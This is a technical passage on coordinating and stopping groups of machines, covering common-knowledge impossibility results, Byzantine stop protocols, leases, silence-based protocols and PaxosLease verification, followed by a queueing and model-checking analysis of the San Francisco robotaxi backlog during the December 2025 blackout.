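The proof is by induction. Suppose some protocol guarantees joint attacks, and take a run in which the generals attack after the smallest possible number of delivered messages. That number is not zero, because generals who have received nothing have no plan to attack. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general attacks alone, the recipient must attack even if the message is lost. The generals would therefore also attack after one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the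 choice of run.

What the generals lack is common knowledge. A group has common knowledge of a fact p if everyone knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows p, and so on without end. With E for "everyone in the group knows that":

`C p = E p and E E p and E E E p and …`

Halpern and Moses prove that generals who follow a correct protocol have common knowledge of the attack whenever they attack. They also prove that where messages may go missing, no exchange of messages can create common knowledge that would not have existed without any messages. Each delivered message adds at most one E, and no finite number of them is enough. (Some facts need no messages. If everyone can see the same clock, then at five o'clock the group has common knowledge that it is five o'clock.)

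The result also applies to the beam if we replace "attack" with "stop". It depends on two assumptions: the network may lose any message, and robots that have received nothing keep driving. An engineer may be unable to change the network but can choose what a robot does when it receives nothing.

Reliable delivery alone does not make exact simultaneity possible. Halpern and Moses consider a link on which each message arrives either immediately or after ε seconds. The sender has to wait ε seconds before it knows that the recipient knows the message. The recipient can't tell which delay occurred, so each further level of "the sender knows that the recipient knows" takes another ε seconds. Common knowledge requires every level, so the two sides never reach it. If the delay were always exactly ε, they would have common knowledge of the message after ε seconds. Because every practical network has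 some uncertainty about timing, Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, no practical system ever gains new common knowledge.

### Guarantees for less than simultaneity

Most groups of machines don't need to stop at exactly the same instant. Weaker requirements include:

- eventual stop: `always (command → eventually all halted)`
- bounded stop: `always (command → within d all halted)`
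- all or none: `always (one halted → eventually all halted)`

The all-or-none requirement is met even if the command never gets through and every machine keeps working, so it can't replace the other two. The requirements that a stop command can meet depend on the network.

| What the network guarantees | What a stop command can achieve |
|---|---|
| Nothing: any message may be lost | None of the three |
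| Every message arrives, but with no limit on the delay | All machines stop eventually |
| All machines receive a message within a known time | All machines stop within a known time |
| As above, and clocks agree to within δ | All machines stop within about δ of one another |

The result in the top row holds even if the generals need not attack simultaneously. Halpern and Moses prove that, under the same two assumptions, no general ever attacks when the protocol must ensure only that if one general attacks, the other attacks at some later time. In the second row, unlimited delays rule out any fixed bound on how far apart the machines stop.

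The bottom row describes a scheduled stop. If every message arrives within 2 seconds and the robots' clocks differ by at most 0.01 seconds, the supervisor can replace "stop now" with "stop when your clock shows T", with T set 2.01 seconds ahead. Both robots have the command by then, and they stop about 0.01 seconds apart instead of up to 2 seconds apart. Halpern and Moses call this state of knowledge timestamped common knowledge, because each robot has it when its own clock shows T. However, a robot that receives the command at once still drives for 2 seconds. That delay is acceptable for two robots carrying a beam, but robots that work independently should each stop as soon as they can.

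A protocol can also make success highly probable rather than certain. If the network loses each message with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and the supervisor sends six copies, the chance of losing all six is one in a million. Halpern and Moses note that such a protocol is easy to design under suitable assumptions about delivery. The independence assumption is doubtful, since a robot behind a steel rack will probably miss all six copies.

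### All or none when some machines are faulty

A machine that crashes sends no more messages. A hacked or damaged machine may do worse, such as announcing a stop that nobody ordered, or reporting a real stop to half the group and denying it to the rest. Computer scientists call a machine Byzantine if it may behave in any way.

Fruzsa, Kuznets and Schmid (2021), in *Fire!*, define an all-or-none problem for groups with such members, called Firing Rebels with Relay. An event named START may occur at any agent, and the agents may respond with an action named FIRE. For a group that must stop, START is the arrival of the stop command and FIRE is the act of stopping. At most f agents are faulty. In these terms, the specification has three conditions:

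- Correctness: if at least 2f + 1 agents learn that the command reached a correct agent, then all correct agents eventually stop.
- Unforgeability: if a correct agent stops, then the command did reach a correct agent.
- Relay: if one correct agent stops, then all correct agents eventually stop.

If agents can fail only by crashing, stopping the group is easy. Any agent that receives the stop command, directly or from another agent, stops and notifies all the others. Under this rule, however, a single Byzantine agent could stop all the others by sending a false notification.

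Counting notices solves this. Suppose there are four robots, of which one may be faulty (f = 1). A robot that receives the command notifies all the others. A robot that has notices from two different robots, counting its own, also sends one, because at least one of the two came from a correct robot. A robot stops once it has three. At least two of those three came from correct robots, which sent them to everyone, so every correct robot eventually has two notices and sends its own. Each correct robot then has the three notices it needs to stop. The faulty robot therefore cannot trigger a stop by itself, or keep the other correct robots from stopping once one has stopped.

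Fruzsa and colleagues ask what an agent must know before it may act. An agent cannot have knowledge in the strict sense, because a faulty agent may remember events that never happened, and no agent can rule out that it is faulty. Fruzsa and colleagues therefore use a weaker notion, belief. An agent believes a fact when it knows that the fact holds if the agent is not faulty.

`B p = K (correct → p)`

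Fruzsa and colleagues weaken the requirement again, to "hope", for what agents must establish about one another. An agent hopes that p if it believes p whenever it is correct. An agent may stop only when the group has eventual common hope that the command occurred. The paper proves that in this problem the agents attain eventual common hope as soon as they attain its lowest level, at which every agent will eventually hope that the command occurred, so they need not establish an infinite series of levels separately. It presents the result as a step towards practical protocols rather than as a protocol.

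The specification sets no deadline. Its relay condition is a form of eventual coordination, which requires that notices between correct robots eventually arrive. The specification places no requirements on faulty robots. A hacked robot may keep driving while all the others stand still, and someone has to cut its power separately.

An engineer might reasonably choose not to require unforgeability. In a chemical plant, a false stop loses a day's production but a missed one may kill people, so it may be better to let any single machine stop the whole group. In a fleet of delivery drones over a city, that rule could let one compromised drone ground the rest. The counting rule also has a drawback in the plant. If only one of four machines receives a genuine command, all four may keep working under the specification.

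### Permissions that expire

All these protocols stop a machine by getting a message to it. A lease instead lets the machine act only while it holds a permission that expires by itself, so the machine has to keep asking for a new one and must stop if none arrives.

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, introduced the idea for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. A workstation might obtain a 10-second lease on a file. During those 10 seconds the server lets nobody change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation has crashed or the network is down, the server waits for the lease to run out and then makes the change without needing a reply.

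The supervisor's computer grants the leases for a group of robots. To stop the group, it stops granting them. Each robot then stops when its lease expires, even if the network loses or delays every later message.

The guarantee depends on when a robot starts its timer. Suppose a lease lasts L = 10 seconds and the robot starts counting when the grant arrives. If the grant spends 30 seconds in a queue, the robot could work until 40 seconds after the supervisor's computer issued it. Gray and Cheriton shorten the lease at the receiving end by the message delay and an allowance for clock error, which requires a figure for the delay. The robot doesn't need that figure if it counts from when it sent the request. The request always precedes the grant, so this timer never starts too late. The robot discards any grant that arrives after the 10 seconds are over.

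Clocks are not perfect, so the bound needs a correction. If the robot's clock runs slow by at most a fraction r, then while it counts L seconds, at most L/(1 − r) seconds really pass. The robot sent its request no later than the grant, so:

`time from last grant to halt ≤ L/(1 − r)`

With L = 10 seconds and r = 0.0001, which corresponds to a clock that loses almost 9 seconds a day, the bound is about 10.001 seconds. The delay of messages does not appear in it. As a property of each robot:

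`always (no grant in the past L/(1 − r) → halted)`

A robot that has begun to lift a load can't simply freeze. If its longest action takes 4 seconds and it checks the lease only before each action, the bound grows to about 14 seconds. If it instead starts only actions that will finish before the lease expires, the bound doesn't change.

Halpern and Moses's theorem does not rule this out, because their generals do nothing when no message arrives, whereas these robots stop. But the theorem still applies when the robots must act together. If one robot's renewal arrives and the other's is lost, one stops while the other continues, so leases do not protect the beam. To protect it, the robots need a more direct link, such as a force sensor at each end that detects when the partner has stopped.

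The bound depends on the robot's program running on time as well as on its clock. A program may check its lease, find 5 seconds left, and then lose the processor to other work for a minute. When it resumes, it sends the motor command it had already selected, even though the lease has expired. A separate hardware timer that cuts the motors when the lease runs out prevents this, provided that cutting the motors is safe.

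The drawback of leases is that a long enough outage stops healthy machines. A robot that requests a new 10-second lease every 3 seconds, and normally gets an answer within a second, can keep working through any outage of up to 5 seconds. An outage of more than 10 seconds stops every robot in the group, including those whose work did not depend on the supervisor. Lengthening the lease lets robots work through longer outages but delays every real stop by the same amount. A lease is useless if it is so short that it expires before it reaches the robot.

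Reducing network traffic is a weaker reason to choose a long lease. In Gray and Cheriton's analysis of file access, based on a trace from one workstation, a 10-second lease cut the traffic for keeping copies consistent to a tenth of its level without leases, and longer leases saved little more. The main tradeoff in choosing L for a group of robots is between stopping late and stopping unnecessarily.

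### Information from missing messages

A robot with an expired lease acts on the absence of a message. Other protocols also use silence, but as permission to go ahead.

Leslie Lamport pointed out that if processes have clocks and messages arrive within a known time, a process can convey information by not sending anything. Nataf, Goren and Moses (2022) study these silences, called null messages, in *Null Messages, Information and Coordination*. Silence is informative only if the recipient would have received a message in other circumstances. Suppose an agent sends a warning whenever a door is open and nothing when it is closed. If the agent cannot fail, a colleague who receives no warning knows that the door is closed. If the agent can crash, the colleague knows only that the door is closed or the agent has crashed.

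*Silence* (Goren and Moses, 2018) shows how agents can rely on silence even when some of them may have crashed. Suppose at most f agents can crash, and f + 1 agents would each send a warning if there were a problem. At least one of those f + 1 agents must be working, so if none of them sends a warning, there is no problem. Goren and Moses call such a group a silent choir.

Their main example is atomic commitment, another all-or-none problem. Several agents vote on a joint action, and they must either all carry it out ("commit") or all call it off ("abort"). An agent may commit only if everyone voted yes, so any agent can make the whole group decline by voting no. The group may abort only if someone voted no or crashed.

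Take three agents, A, B and C, of which one may crash. Each round is long enough for every message sent in it to arrive. Goren and Moses's STEALTH protocol then works like this when all three vote yes:

1. B and C each send A a message to say that they vote yes.
2. A, now certain of all three votes, sends B a confirmation.
3. Nobody sends anything, and at the end of the round all three commit.

C commits without receiving any messages. If anyone had voted no, A would not have sent B a confirmation, and both A and B would have sent C an error message in the third round. A crash could have prevented one of these error messages, but only one agent can crash, so C would still have received the other. A and B are the silent choir. If A had been its only member, C could not have distinguished a unanimous yes from a crash.

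The Silent Choir theorem states that no method can do this with fewer messages. Suppose agent C learns B's vote although no message, or chain of messages, leads from B to C. Then at the start of the round in which C learns it, more than f agents, counting B, must either be faulty in that run or already have information from B. In a run without crashes, B's message must therefore have reached at least f other agents. Otherwise C could not rule out a run in which B voted no and everyone who might have noticed crashed before reporting it.

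Three messages are also the fewest any protocol can use here when nothing goes wrong. The general minimum is n + f − 1 for n agents of which f may crash. An earlier protocol by Guerraoui and Wang also achieved this minimum, but took n + 2f rounds. For ten agents of which three may crash, that is 16 rounds, compared with 3 for STEALTH.

Nataf and colleagues point out that a silent choir is necessary for this kind of inference but does not guarantee it. Even when more than f agents have the information, the recipient may be unable to deduce it from their silence. They also give an example in which relying on silence can lower the cost of communication. A source can reach three intermediate agents at low cost, but the links from those agents to the recipient have a high cost, and two agents may crash. An ordinary chain of messages costs 1,001 units, while a protocol that relies on silence costs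 2 units in the best case and 3,003 in the worst.

All of these results assume that the network delivers every message on time. Without that guarantee, a machine cannot safely treat silence as permission to proceed. Over the warehouse radio, for example, both error messages might go missing, and C would then commit to an action that someone had vetoed. Treating silence as an order to stop, as a lease does, is safe on any network because a missing message can only stop a robot too early.

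### Establishing that everyone has stopped

A technician who wants to enter the robots' area needs to know that the whole group has stopped. Each robot knows only whether it has stopped, so the information is spread across the group and no single robot has all of it. Halpern and Moses call this distributed knowledge. They describe detecting such a fact, for example a deadlock, as moving the knowledge from the group to at least one member.

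Asking each robot in turn whether it is idle does not show that the whole group has stopped if robots can give each other jobs. Suppose the supervisor's computer asks robot A, which is idle, and then robot B. Between the two questions, B hands A a job and becomes idle. Both robots truthfully report that they are idle, but A is working again by the time B answers. Even if both robots are idle at the same moment, a job message may be on its way between them.

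Counting messages helps, but one count is not enough. Suppose each robot also reports how many job messages it has sent and received. A reports 0 sent and 0 received. Then B sends A a job, A starts it and sends B a follow-up job, and B finishes that. B now reports 1 sent and 1 received. The totals match and both robots said they were idle, yet A is still working.

A second round of questions, begun after the first has ended, reveals the error because A's counts have changed. The group has stopped if every robot reports in both rounds that it is idle, and both rounds give the same totals, with as many messages received as sent. The counts never decrease, so equal totals mean that no robot sent or received anything between its two answers. An idle robot starts work only when a message arrives, and none is still in transit. Computer scientists call this task termination detection.

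A more general method is the consistent snapshot, which Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport published in 1985. One process records its own state and sends a marker on each of its outgoing channels before sending anything else. A process that receives a marker for the first time does the same. It then records every message that arrives on each of its other incoming channels until a marker arrives there. The snapshot includes these messages because they were in transit when it was taken. The method requires channels that lose nothing and deliver messages in order.

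The recorded state may never have existed at any single instant, because the processes recorded their parts at different times. But the system could have passed through it on the way from its state when the snapshot began to its state when the snapshot ended. So if "all idle and no job in transit" is true in the recorded state, it is also true at the end, because nothing can make it false again. The method is unsuitable for conditions that come and go, such as whether a corridor is empty, because a snapshot does not establish that they hold now.

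Even if faulty processes behave arbitrarily, the correct processes in a group can confirm that they have all finished. *Byzantine Consensus in the Common Case* (Goren and Moses, 2019) describes a protocol in which a process that has decided stays silent for a round, while one that has not asks for help. A process that hears no request knows that all correct processes have decided, and it can halt. It does not need a silent choir (a set of silent processes large enough to include a correct one), because the conclusion concerns only correct processes, and any undecided one would have asked. Robots could do the same by reporting while they are still moving, but only on a network that delivers every report in time.

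With leases, the supervisor's computer can establish that the group has stopped without receiving anything. It needs to wait long enough after its last grant, and its own clock may be wrong too. The worst case is a slow clock on the robot and a fast one at the supervisor. Trencséni (2026), in *PaxosLease Revisited*, gives the corresponding condition for a protocol in which several servers grant a lease together. If every clock is accurate to within a fraction r, the side that grants the lease must count at least

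`L × (1 + r)/(1 − r)`

seconds on its own clock. For L = 10 and r = 0.0001, that is about 10.002 seconds, plus the time to finish an action. The technician can then go in, on the assumption that no robot has a defect that makes it ignore its lease. A count or a snapshot would need answers from the robots, so it would never finish if one of them had lost its connection.

A delayed restart command can also undo a stop. If the supervisor sent it before the stop and the network delivers it afterwards, a robot may start moving with the technician beside it. Numbering the commands prevents this, as long as each robot ignores any command with a lower number than the highest it has received and keeps that number when it loses power.

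### Three replicas on one side, two on the other

If a single server grants the leases, every robot stops when that server crashes. Engineers therefore run the service on several servers, called replicas, which keep copies of the same records. But replicas that lose contact with one another can make conflicting decisions. For example, one half might order a stop while the other half keeps renewing leases.

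The usual protection is to require a majority. With five replicas, a decision counts as committed only after at least three have accepted it:

`always (commit → a majority has accepted)`

Any two groups of three replicas out of five share at least one member, because 3 + 3 is more than 5. That replica will not accept two conflicting decisions, so the service cannot commit both.

Suppose a network fault separates three of five replicas from the other two. The three can continue, but the two cannot commit anything. The two receive no messages from the three, whether the three have crashed or are still working on the far side of the fault. Committing alone would be harmless in the first case but could produce a conflict in the second, so the two must not commit in either case. They defer a client's request if they keep it until the connection returns, and decline it if they send back an error.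 If the network instead splits the five replicas into groups of two, two and one, no group can commit, even though every replica works.

A request may take effect even if the client receives an error or a timeout. A replica may have accepted the request just before the network split, and the service may still commit it after the connection returns. In that situation, a client can safely repeat a stop command, but it should check what happened before repeating a restart command.

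Many such services have a leader that handles all requests. If the leader is one of the two separated replicas, it can't commit anything new, but it might still answer queries from its own records while the other three choose a new leader and update theirs. It could then report to a robot that no stop is in force when the other three have already committed one. A lease on the leadership prevents this, because the old leader must stop answering when its lease runs out and the others may not install a new leader before then.

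If the leader also grants leases to the robots, the delays add up. With 10-second leases at both levels, the old leader may grant a robot a new lease just before its own lease expires. The robot may keep working for up to about 20.002 seconds after the majority last renewed the leader's lease. To guarantee a stop within 10 seconds, an engineer has to divide those 10 seconds between the two levels.

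PaxosLease is a protocol that lets a majority of servers grant a lease to one owner at a time. It was first described in 2012, and two database systems, Keyspace and ScalienDB, used it. Nobody had model checked it until Trencséni wrote it in TLA+, a specification language for concurrent systems, and checked it with the model checker TLC. He found subtle errors in the original rules and changed three rules, two of them because safety required it.

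One error involved delayed messages. An owner obtains a lease, releases it and later obtains another. The request and release for the old lease reach one server only after it has recorded the new one. The old request replaces the new lease in the server's records, and the old release then deletes that entry. The server now lists the lease as free and can help a rival get a majority while the owner is still working. This can happen even when no server crashes and every message is genuine. Under the corrected rule, a server rejects any request with a lower number than one it has already accepted.

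Even after these corrections, different claims about the protocol rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Claim about PaxosLease | Evidence that Trencséni gives |
|---|---|
| There is never more than one owner, in particular finite models | Model checking with TLC |
| The lease times are long enough despite clock error | Machine-checked proof of the arithmetic |
| There is never more than one owner, for any number of servers | An argument in prose |
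| Someone eventually obtains the lease | No proof; requires message delivery, accurate timers and an available majority |
| The older C++ programs follow the protocol | An audit, which found errors |

The prose argument is convincing, but readers presumably found the original description of the protocol convincing too. *LeaseGuard* (2025) goes further by providing TLA+ specifications and correctness proofs for a related protocol, a leader lease for the widely used replication protocol Raft. Such proofs cover the protocol as specified and assume that clock error stays within a stated limit. They do not establish that a program written in another language follows the same rules.

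They also don't guarantee progress unless someone has stated and proved that separately. In PaxosLease, two candidates can keep overriding each other's proposals so that neither obtains the lease. Implementations avoid this by making each candidate wait a random time before trying again.

A PaxosLease server must also decline to act for a time after a restart. Servers store their promises only in memory, so a server that crashes loses its record of which lease it granted. If it answered requests immediately after restarting, it could help a second owner win a majority. It therefore ignores all lease messages until any lease it may have granted before the crash has expired. Trencséni used TLC to check how long this wait must be in models with two servers, two candidates and clocks of equal speed. TLC found no run with two owners when the wait equalled the owner's lease, but it found one when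 the wait was one time unit shorter.

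## A robotaxi fleet that waits for human answers

A warehouse robot that stops when messages fail to arrive usually does little harm. Driverless taxis in San Francisco followed a similar rule on 20 December 2025. A car unsure about a junction asked a person for confirmation and waited there for the answer. That evening, so many cars asked at once that the people answering them fell behind.

### The evening of 20 December 2025

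A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then go in order of arrival. Sometimes a car first asks a remote assistant, a person in an operations centre, for confirmation. Waymo explains in *Advice, not control* (2026) that these assistants answer requests from the cars but do not drive them or monitor them continuously. A car may reject an assistant's advice.

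Three days after the blackout, Waymo stated in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests had created a backlog. Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services. Some signals failed as early as noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. The cars wait until an assistant has dealt with their request, so some stayed at the junctions. At about 5:55 pm, the company suspended its service. It told the cars to pull over and park, brought them back to their depots in waves, and resumed most of the service the next day.

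Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the CPUC's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, staff or first responders had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times. (SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure must refer to stops, since only 829 cars were there.)

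*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) presents the city's own records, which list 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. A stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and a city transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The agency warns that these records undercount the problem because staff were busy with the emergency.

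Experts quoted in an early report, Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), suspected instead that the mobile network had failed and cut the cars off from their assistants. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* repeats this explanation. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* considers as possible causes a failed network, cars that rejected the advice they received, and poor handling of requests when there were too many for the assistants to answer. Waymo's account supports the last explanation. That explanation also fits the fact that most cars eventually drove on, although a patchy network could have produced the same pattern. The request logs would settle the question, but they are not public.

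### The deferral of a single car

A car that waits for confirmation is deferring. Let `request` be true when it asks, `answer` when an assistant replies and `fallback` when the car gives up waiting and does something else. The fallback might be to cross as at any four-way stop, to turn away from the junction or to park out of traffic. The car should then satisfy two formulas:

- `always (request → within d (answer or fallback))`
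- `always (waiting → safe)`

A car can meet the first formula without any help if it has a timer and a fallback that works. Waymo's description of its rule includes neither. A car that simply waits meets the formula only under an assumption about people:

`always (request → within d answer)`

If an engineer models one car and one remote assistant in a model checker and assumes that the assistant always answers within d, the check succeeds, and it would succeed for each of the other cars too. The second formula may also hold, because a car that stands at a dark junction for a few seconds with its hazard lights on behaves much like a cautious driver.

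Both results depend on the answer arriving in time, which depends in turn on how many other cars are asking. A model of one car leaves this out. The number of people on duty and the time they take per answer are therefore environment assumptions, like message delay on a network. `safe` also depends on the other cars, because five waiting cars can block a junction where one would only slow traffic. One resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his apartment.

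Smith has argued for years that a stop should have to meet a minimum standard to count as a minimal risk condition. In his view, a car is level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help. If it instead pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, it is arguably level 3.

### Eight hundred cars and eight operators

Waymo refused to tell the city's supervisors its ratio of remote operators to cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of seven companies disclosed how often remote assistants intervene. Waymo has published only worldwide figures, of about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026. The numbers in the example below are therefore invented.

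Suppose 800 cars share 8 operators, and an answer takes 30 seconds on average. Each car drives for an average time Z after its last answer and then asks again. Computer scientists call this a closed queue, because a fixed number of customers circulate between driving and waiting. If R is the mean time from a request to the end of the answer, one full cycle of a car takes Z + R. Each cycle contains one request, so the fleet as a whole receives X answers per second, where

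`X = 800/(Z + R)`, and therefore `R = 800/X − Z`

If Z is two hours, or 7,200 seconds, there is hardly any queue and R is about 30 seconds. X is then 800/7,230, or about 0.11 answers per second. Each answer occupies an operator for 30 seconds, so about 3.3 of the 8 operators are busy on average.

In a blackout the cars come upon dark signals again and again. If each car asks 10 minutes after its last answer, the same calculation without a queue would require 38 busy operators. There are only 8, and together they can give at most 8/30 answers per second. With all of them busy, the formula gives

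`R = 800/(8/30) − 600 = 3,000 − 600 = 2,400 seconds`

The mean wait, R, is 40 minutes, or 2,400 seconds. The number of cars standing still is X times R, which is 8/30 × 2,400 = 640. Only 160 cars are driving at any moment.

| Time between an answer and the next request | Busy operators | Mean wait | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 3.3 | 30 seconds | 3 |
| 45 minutes | 8 | 5 minutes | 80 |
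| 30 minutes | 8 | 20 minutes | 320 |
| 10 minutes | 8 | 40 minutes | 640 |

The operators reach their limit when Z falls to about 50 minutes. Above that value, small changes in how often cars ask have little effect on the wait, but below it, every minute taken off Z adds a minute to the mean wait because the operators cannot work any faster. The queue eventually stops growing, but only because stationary cars send no new requests.

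It also builds up quickly. If Z drops suddenly from two hours to 10 minutes, about 250 cars are standing still after five minutes and about 400 after ten. If the company then stopped all new requests, the 8 operators would need 25 minutes to answer the 400 cars. Such a delay may help explain why reports in San Francisco peaked after the suspension, although congestion and the cars' return to their depots probably contributed.

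The real evening seems to have been milder than the example, averaging about two long stops per car in 11 hours. Without the length of each stop, nobody outside Waymo can calculate how many cars were stopped at once.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

The city needed a limit on the number of cars waiting at once, and none of the formulas for a single car contains that number. A property of the fleet might read:

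`always (number of cars waiting ≤ 20)`

Checking the whole fleet directly takes a lot of computation, because 800 cars that are each either driving or waiting have 2^800 combined states. Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids checking every combination by checking each component under an assumption about the rest. Engineers write `⟨A⟩ car ⟨G⟩` to mean that the car guarantees G in any surroundings that satisfy A. If a separate check shows that the surroundings satisfy A, G holds for the whole system.

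The single-car check above established the first part, with timely answers as A. The second part requires checking the operators, who can promise timely answers only under an assumption of their own. Suppose they handle requests in order of arrival and spend at most 30 seconds on each. A new request is then answered within 60 seconds if at most 16 requests are open, including the new one. The operators finish the first eight within 30 seconds and the rest within 60.

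The limit of 16 open requests holds if the fleet never sends more than 16 requests in any 60 seconds. Up to the first late answer, every open request is less than 60 seconds old, so there are at most 16 of them, and the next answer is on time too. There can therefore be no first late answer. The argument looks circular, since it uses timely answers to prove timely answers, but each answer depends only on earlier ones. (This works because a response with a deadline is a safety property. The same circle can go wrong for "eventually", where two components may each wait forever for the other to begin.)

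The remaining obligation is on the fleet, which must send at most 16 requests in any minute. No single car can guarantee this, because it has no influence on the other 799. When each car sends a request every two hours on average, the fleet averages between six and seven a minute. When the interval drops to 10 minutes, the fleet sends 80 a minute at first. A dispatcher program could enforce the limit by restricting how many cars enter the area with dark signals. If nothing enforces the limit, an engineer can only estimate how likely the fleet is to stay within it.

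### Probabilistic model checking

Probabilistic model checking attaches probabilities or rates to the transitions of a model and calculates how likely a property is to hold. The fleet property then becomes:

`P ≥ 0.99 [always during 24 hours (number of cars waiting ≤ 20)]`

If the cars are interchangeable, the model needs to record only how many are waiting, which leaves 801 states. With k cars waiting, the next request arrives at rate (800 − k)/Z. The next answer arrives at rate k/30 while some operators are free, and at rate 8/30 once all 8 are busy. A model checker such as PRISM can solve the equations for this chain of states.

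The fleet passes when Z is two hours. More than 20 cars are waiting at once about one five-millionth of the time, and the chance that this happens at all during a day is below 0.3%. When Z is 10 minutes, the fleet fails, usually within the first minute.

The favourable result assumes that the cars ask independently of one another. If all 800 cars asked at the same moment, the last answer would come after 50 minutes, even if the average stayed at one request per car every two hours. A blackout produces this kind of correlation because one fault darkens the signals in front of many cars. Answers may also take longer, since an assistant needs more time to judge a confused junction. At the city's hearing in March 2026, Waymo said the same surge in requests had slowed its hotline's answers to first responders, so the means of getting stuck cars moved was failing while the cars were getting stuck.

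A modeller can include the common cause as an extra state, "blackout", in which every car asks more often. The formula then has another weakness. Suppose a blackout occurs on one day in a thousand and always leaves 640 cars standing. It adds only 0.1% to the daily chance of failure, so the fleet still passes at 99%. The requirement should therefore apply to each foreseeable emergency separately:

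`for each condition e: P ≥ 0.99 [always (number of cars waiting ≤ 20), given e]`

The list of conditions would include blackouts, earthquakes, and large public events. Someone also has to supply Z for each of them, and nobody has measured how often robotaxis ask for help in a major earthquake. An engineer can instead calculate the shortest interval between requests at which the fleet still meets the requirement. In the example it is roughly 110 minutes, more than twice the interval at which the operators reach their limit, because requests sometimes bunch by chance. The model checker's output may look exact, but whether cars in a damaged city would ask for help less often than that is still a guess.

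### A fault in the rule or a fault in the operation

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the blackout an "operational management failure". The company could not help so many cars at once, and he thought it should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have trouble.

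Waymo put more emphasis on the rule for when a car requests confirmation. It said it had introduced these requests out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. The number of requests was manageable when the fleet was small but became too high under the same rule as the fleet grew.

In the worked example, both diagnoses concern the same inequality. The operators can keep up only if

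`cars × answer time ≤ operators × (Z + answer time)`

With Z at 10 minutes, the left side is 24,000 and the right side is 5,040. Koopman's remedy is to reduce the number of cars, and 8 operators could serve 168. The company could instead keep 39 operators ready, though about 35 would be idle on an ordinary day. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. The third option is to change the rule so that each car asks only about once every 50 minutes. Cars would then cross more junctions without asking, and Waymo's accounts give no figure for how often an assistant had told a car not to go.

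Waymo has worked on both sides of the inequality. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so cars there have more context and send fewer requests. An internal alert goes off when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, so staff can act sooner. Waymo also told the supervisors about a triage system for operational problems. The regional marking should prevent a repeat of what happened in this blackout, but it would not help in an emergency that makes cars send requests about something other than traffic lights.

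A deadline with a fallback would help in more situations, because it limits the wait however few people answer. Suppose each car in the example gave up after 60 seconds and moved out of traffic. With 10 minutes of driving between requests, a car would spend at most 60 seconds in every 660 standing in a lane, so on average no more than 73 cars would be blocking lanes, compared with 640. The rule therefore looks like the more basic fault, although Koopman is surely right that an earlier suspension would have kept many cars off the blocked streets.

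The fallback requires room to move, which a car might not have even after it receives its answer. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. Operators who answer in order of arrival could spend their time on cars at the back of a line while the one at the front waits. Smith suggests that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. A similar jam occurred on 4 July 2026 with a different cause. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a line of Waymos that did not drive around a disabled Waymo in front of them.

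### What regulators have required since

The CPUC and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said after the blackout that they were looking into it. Neither appears to have published a finding on the cause of the backlog. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the new rules that the DMV adopted that month after almost two years of preparation.

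Since July 2026, one of these rules has required staff to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced another, which gives a company two minutes to direct its fleet out of an area that local officials have closed. The DMV can also limit the size of a fleet. Remote assistants need training and a driving licence, but the Assembly's overview mentions neither a minimum number of assistants nor a time limit for answering a car.

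Companies must also report immobilised vehicles, including whether several were stuck at the same time. A vehicle counts as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for 40 minutes, receives its answer and drives on does not count, so the definition would have excluded more than 96% of the long stops on the night of the blackout. The CPUC's own measure includes such stops, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its quarterly figures. SFMTA has asked the commission to reject such claims. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal from September, covers exemptions, permits, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but has no section on stoppages.

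A new state law, Senate Bill 1246, comes closer to covering the fleet as a whole. From July 2028, companies must notify local governments during systemwide failures and provide technicians who can come to the scene, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* adds that cities will be able to penalise a company whose car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes in an emergency. The ambulance incident on 20 December would have qualified for this penalty. The law sets no deadline for a car that holds up only ordinary traffic while it waits for an answer.

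## Robots that decline under social, legal and ethical rules

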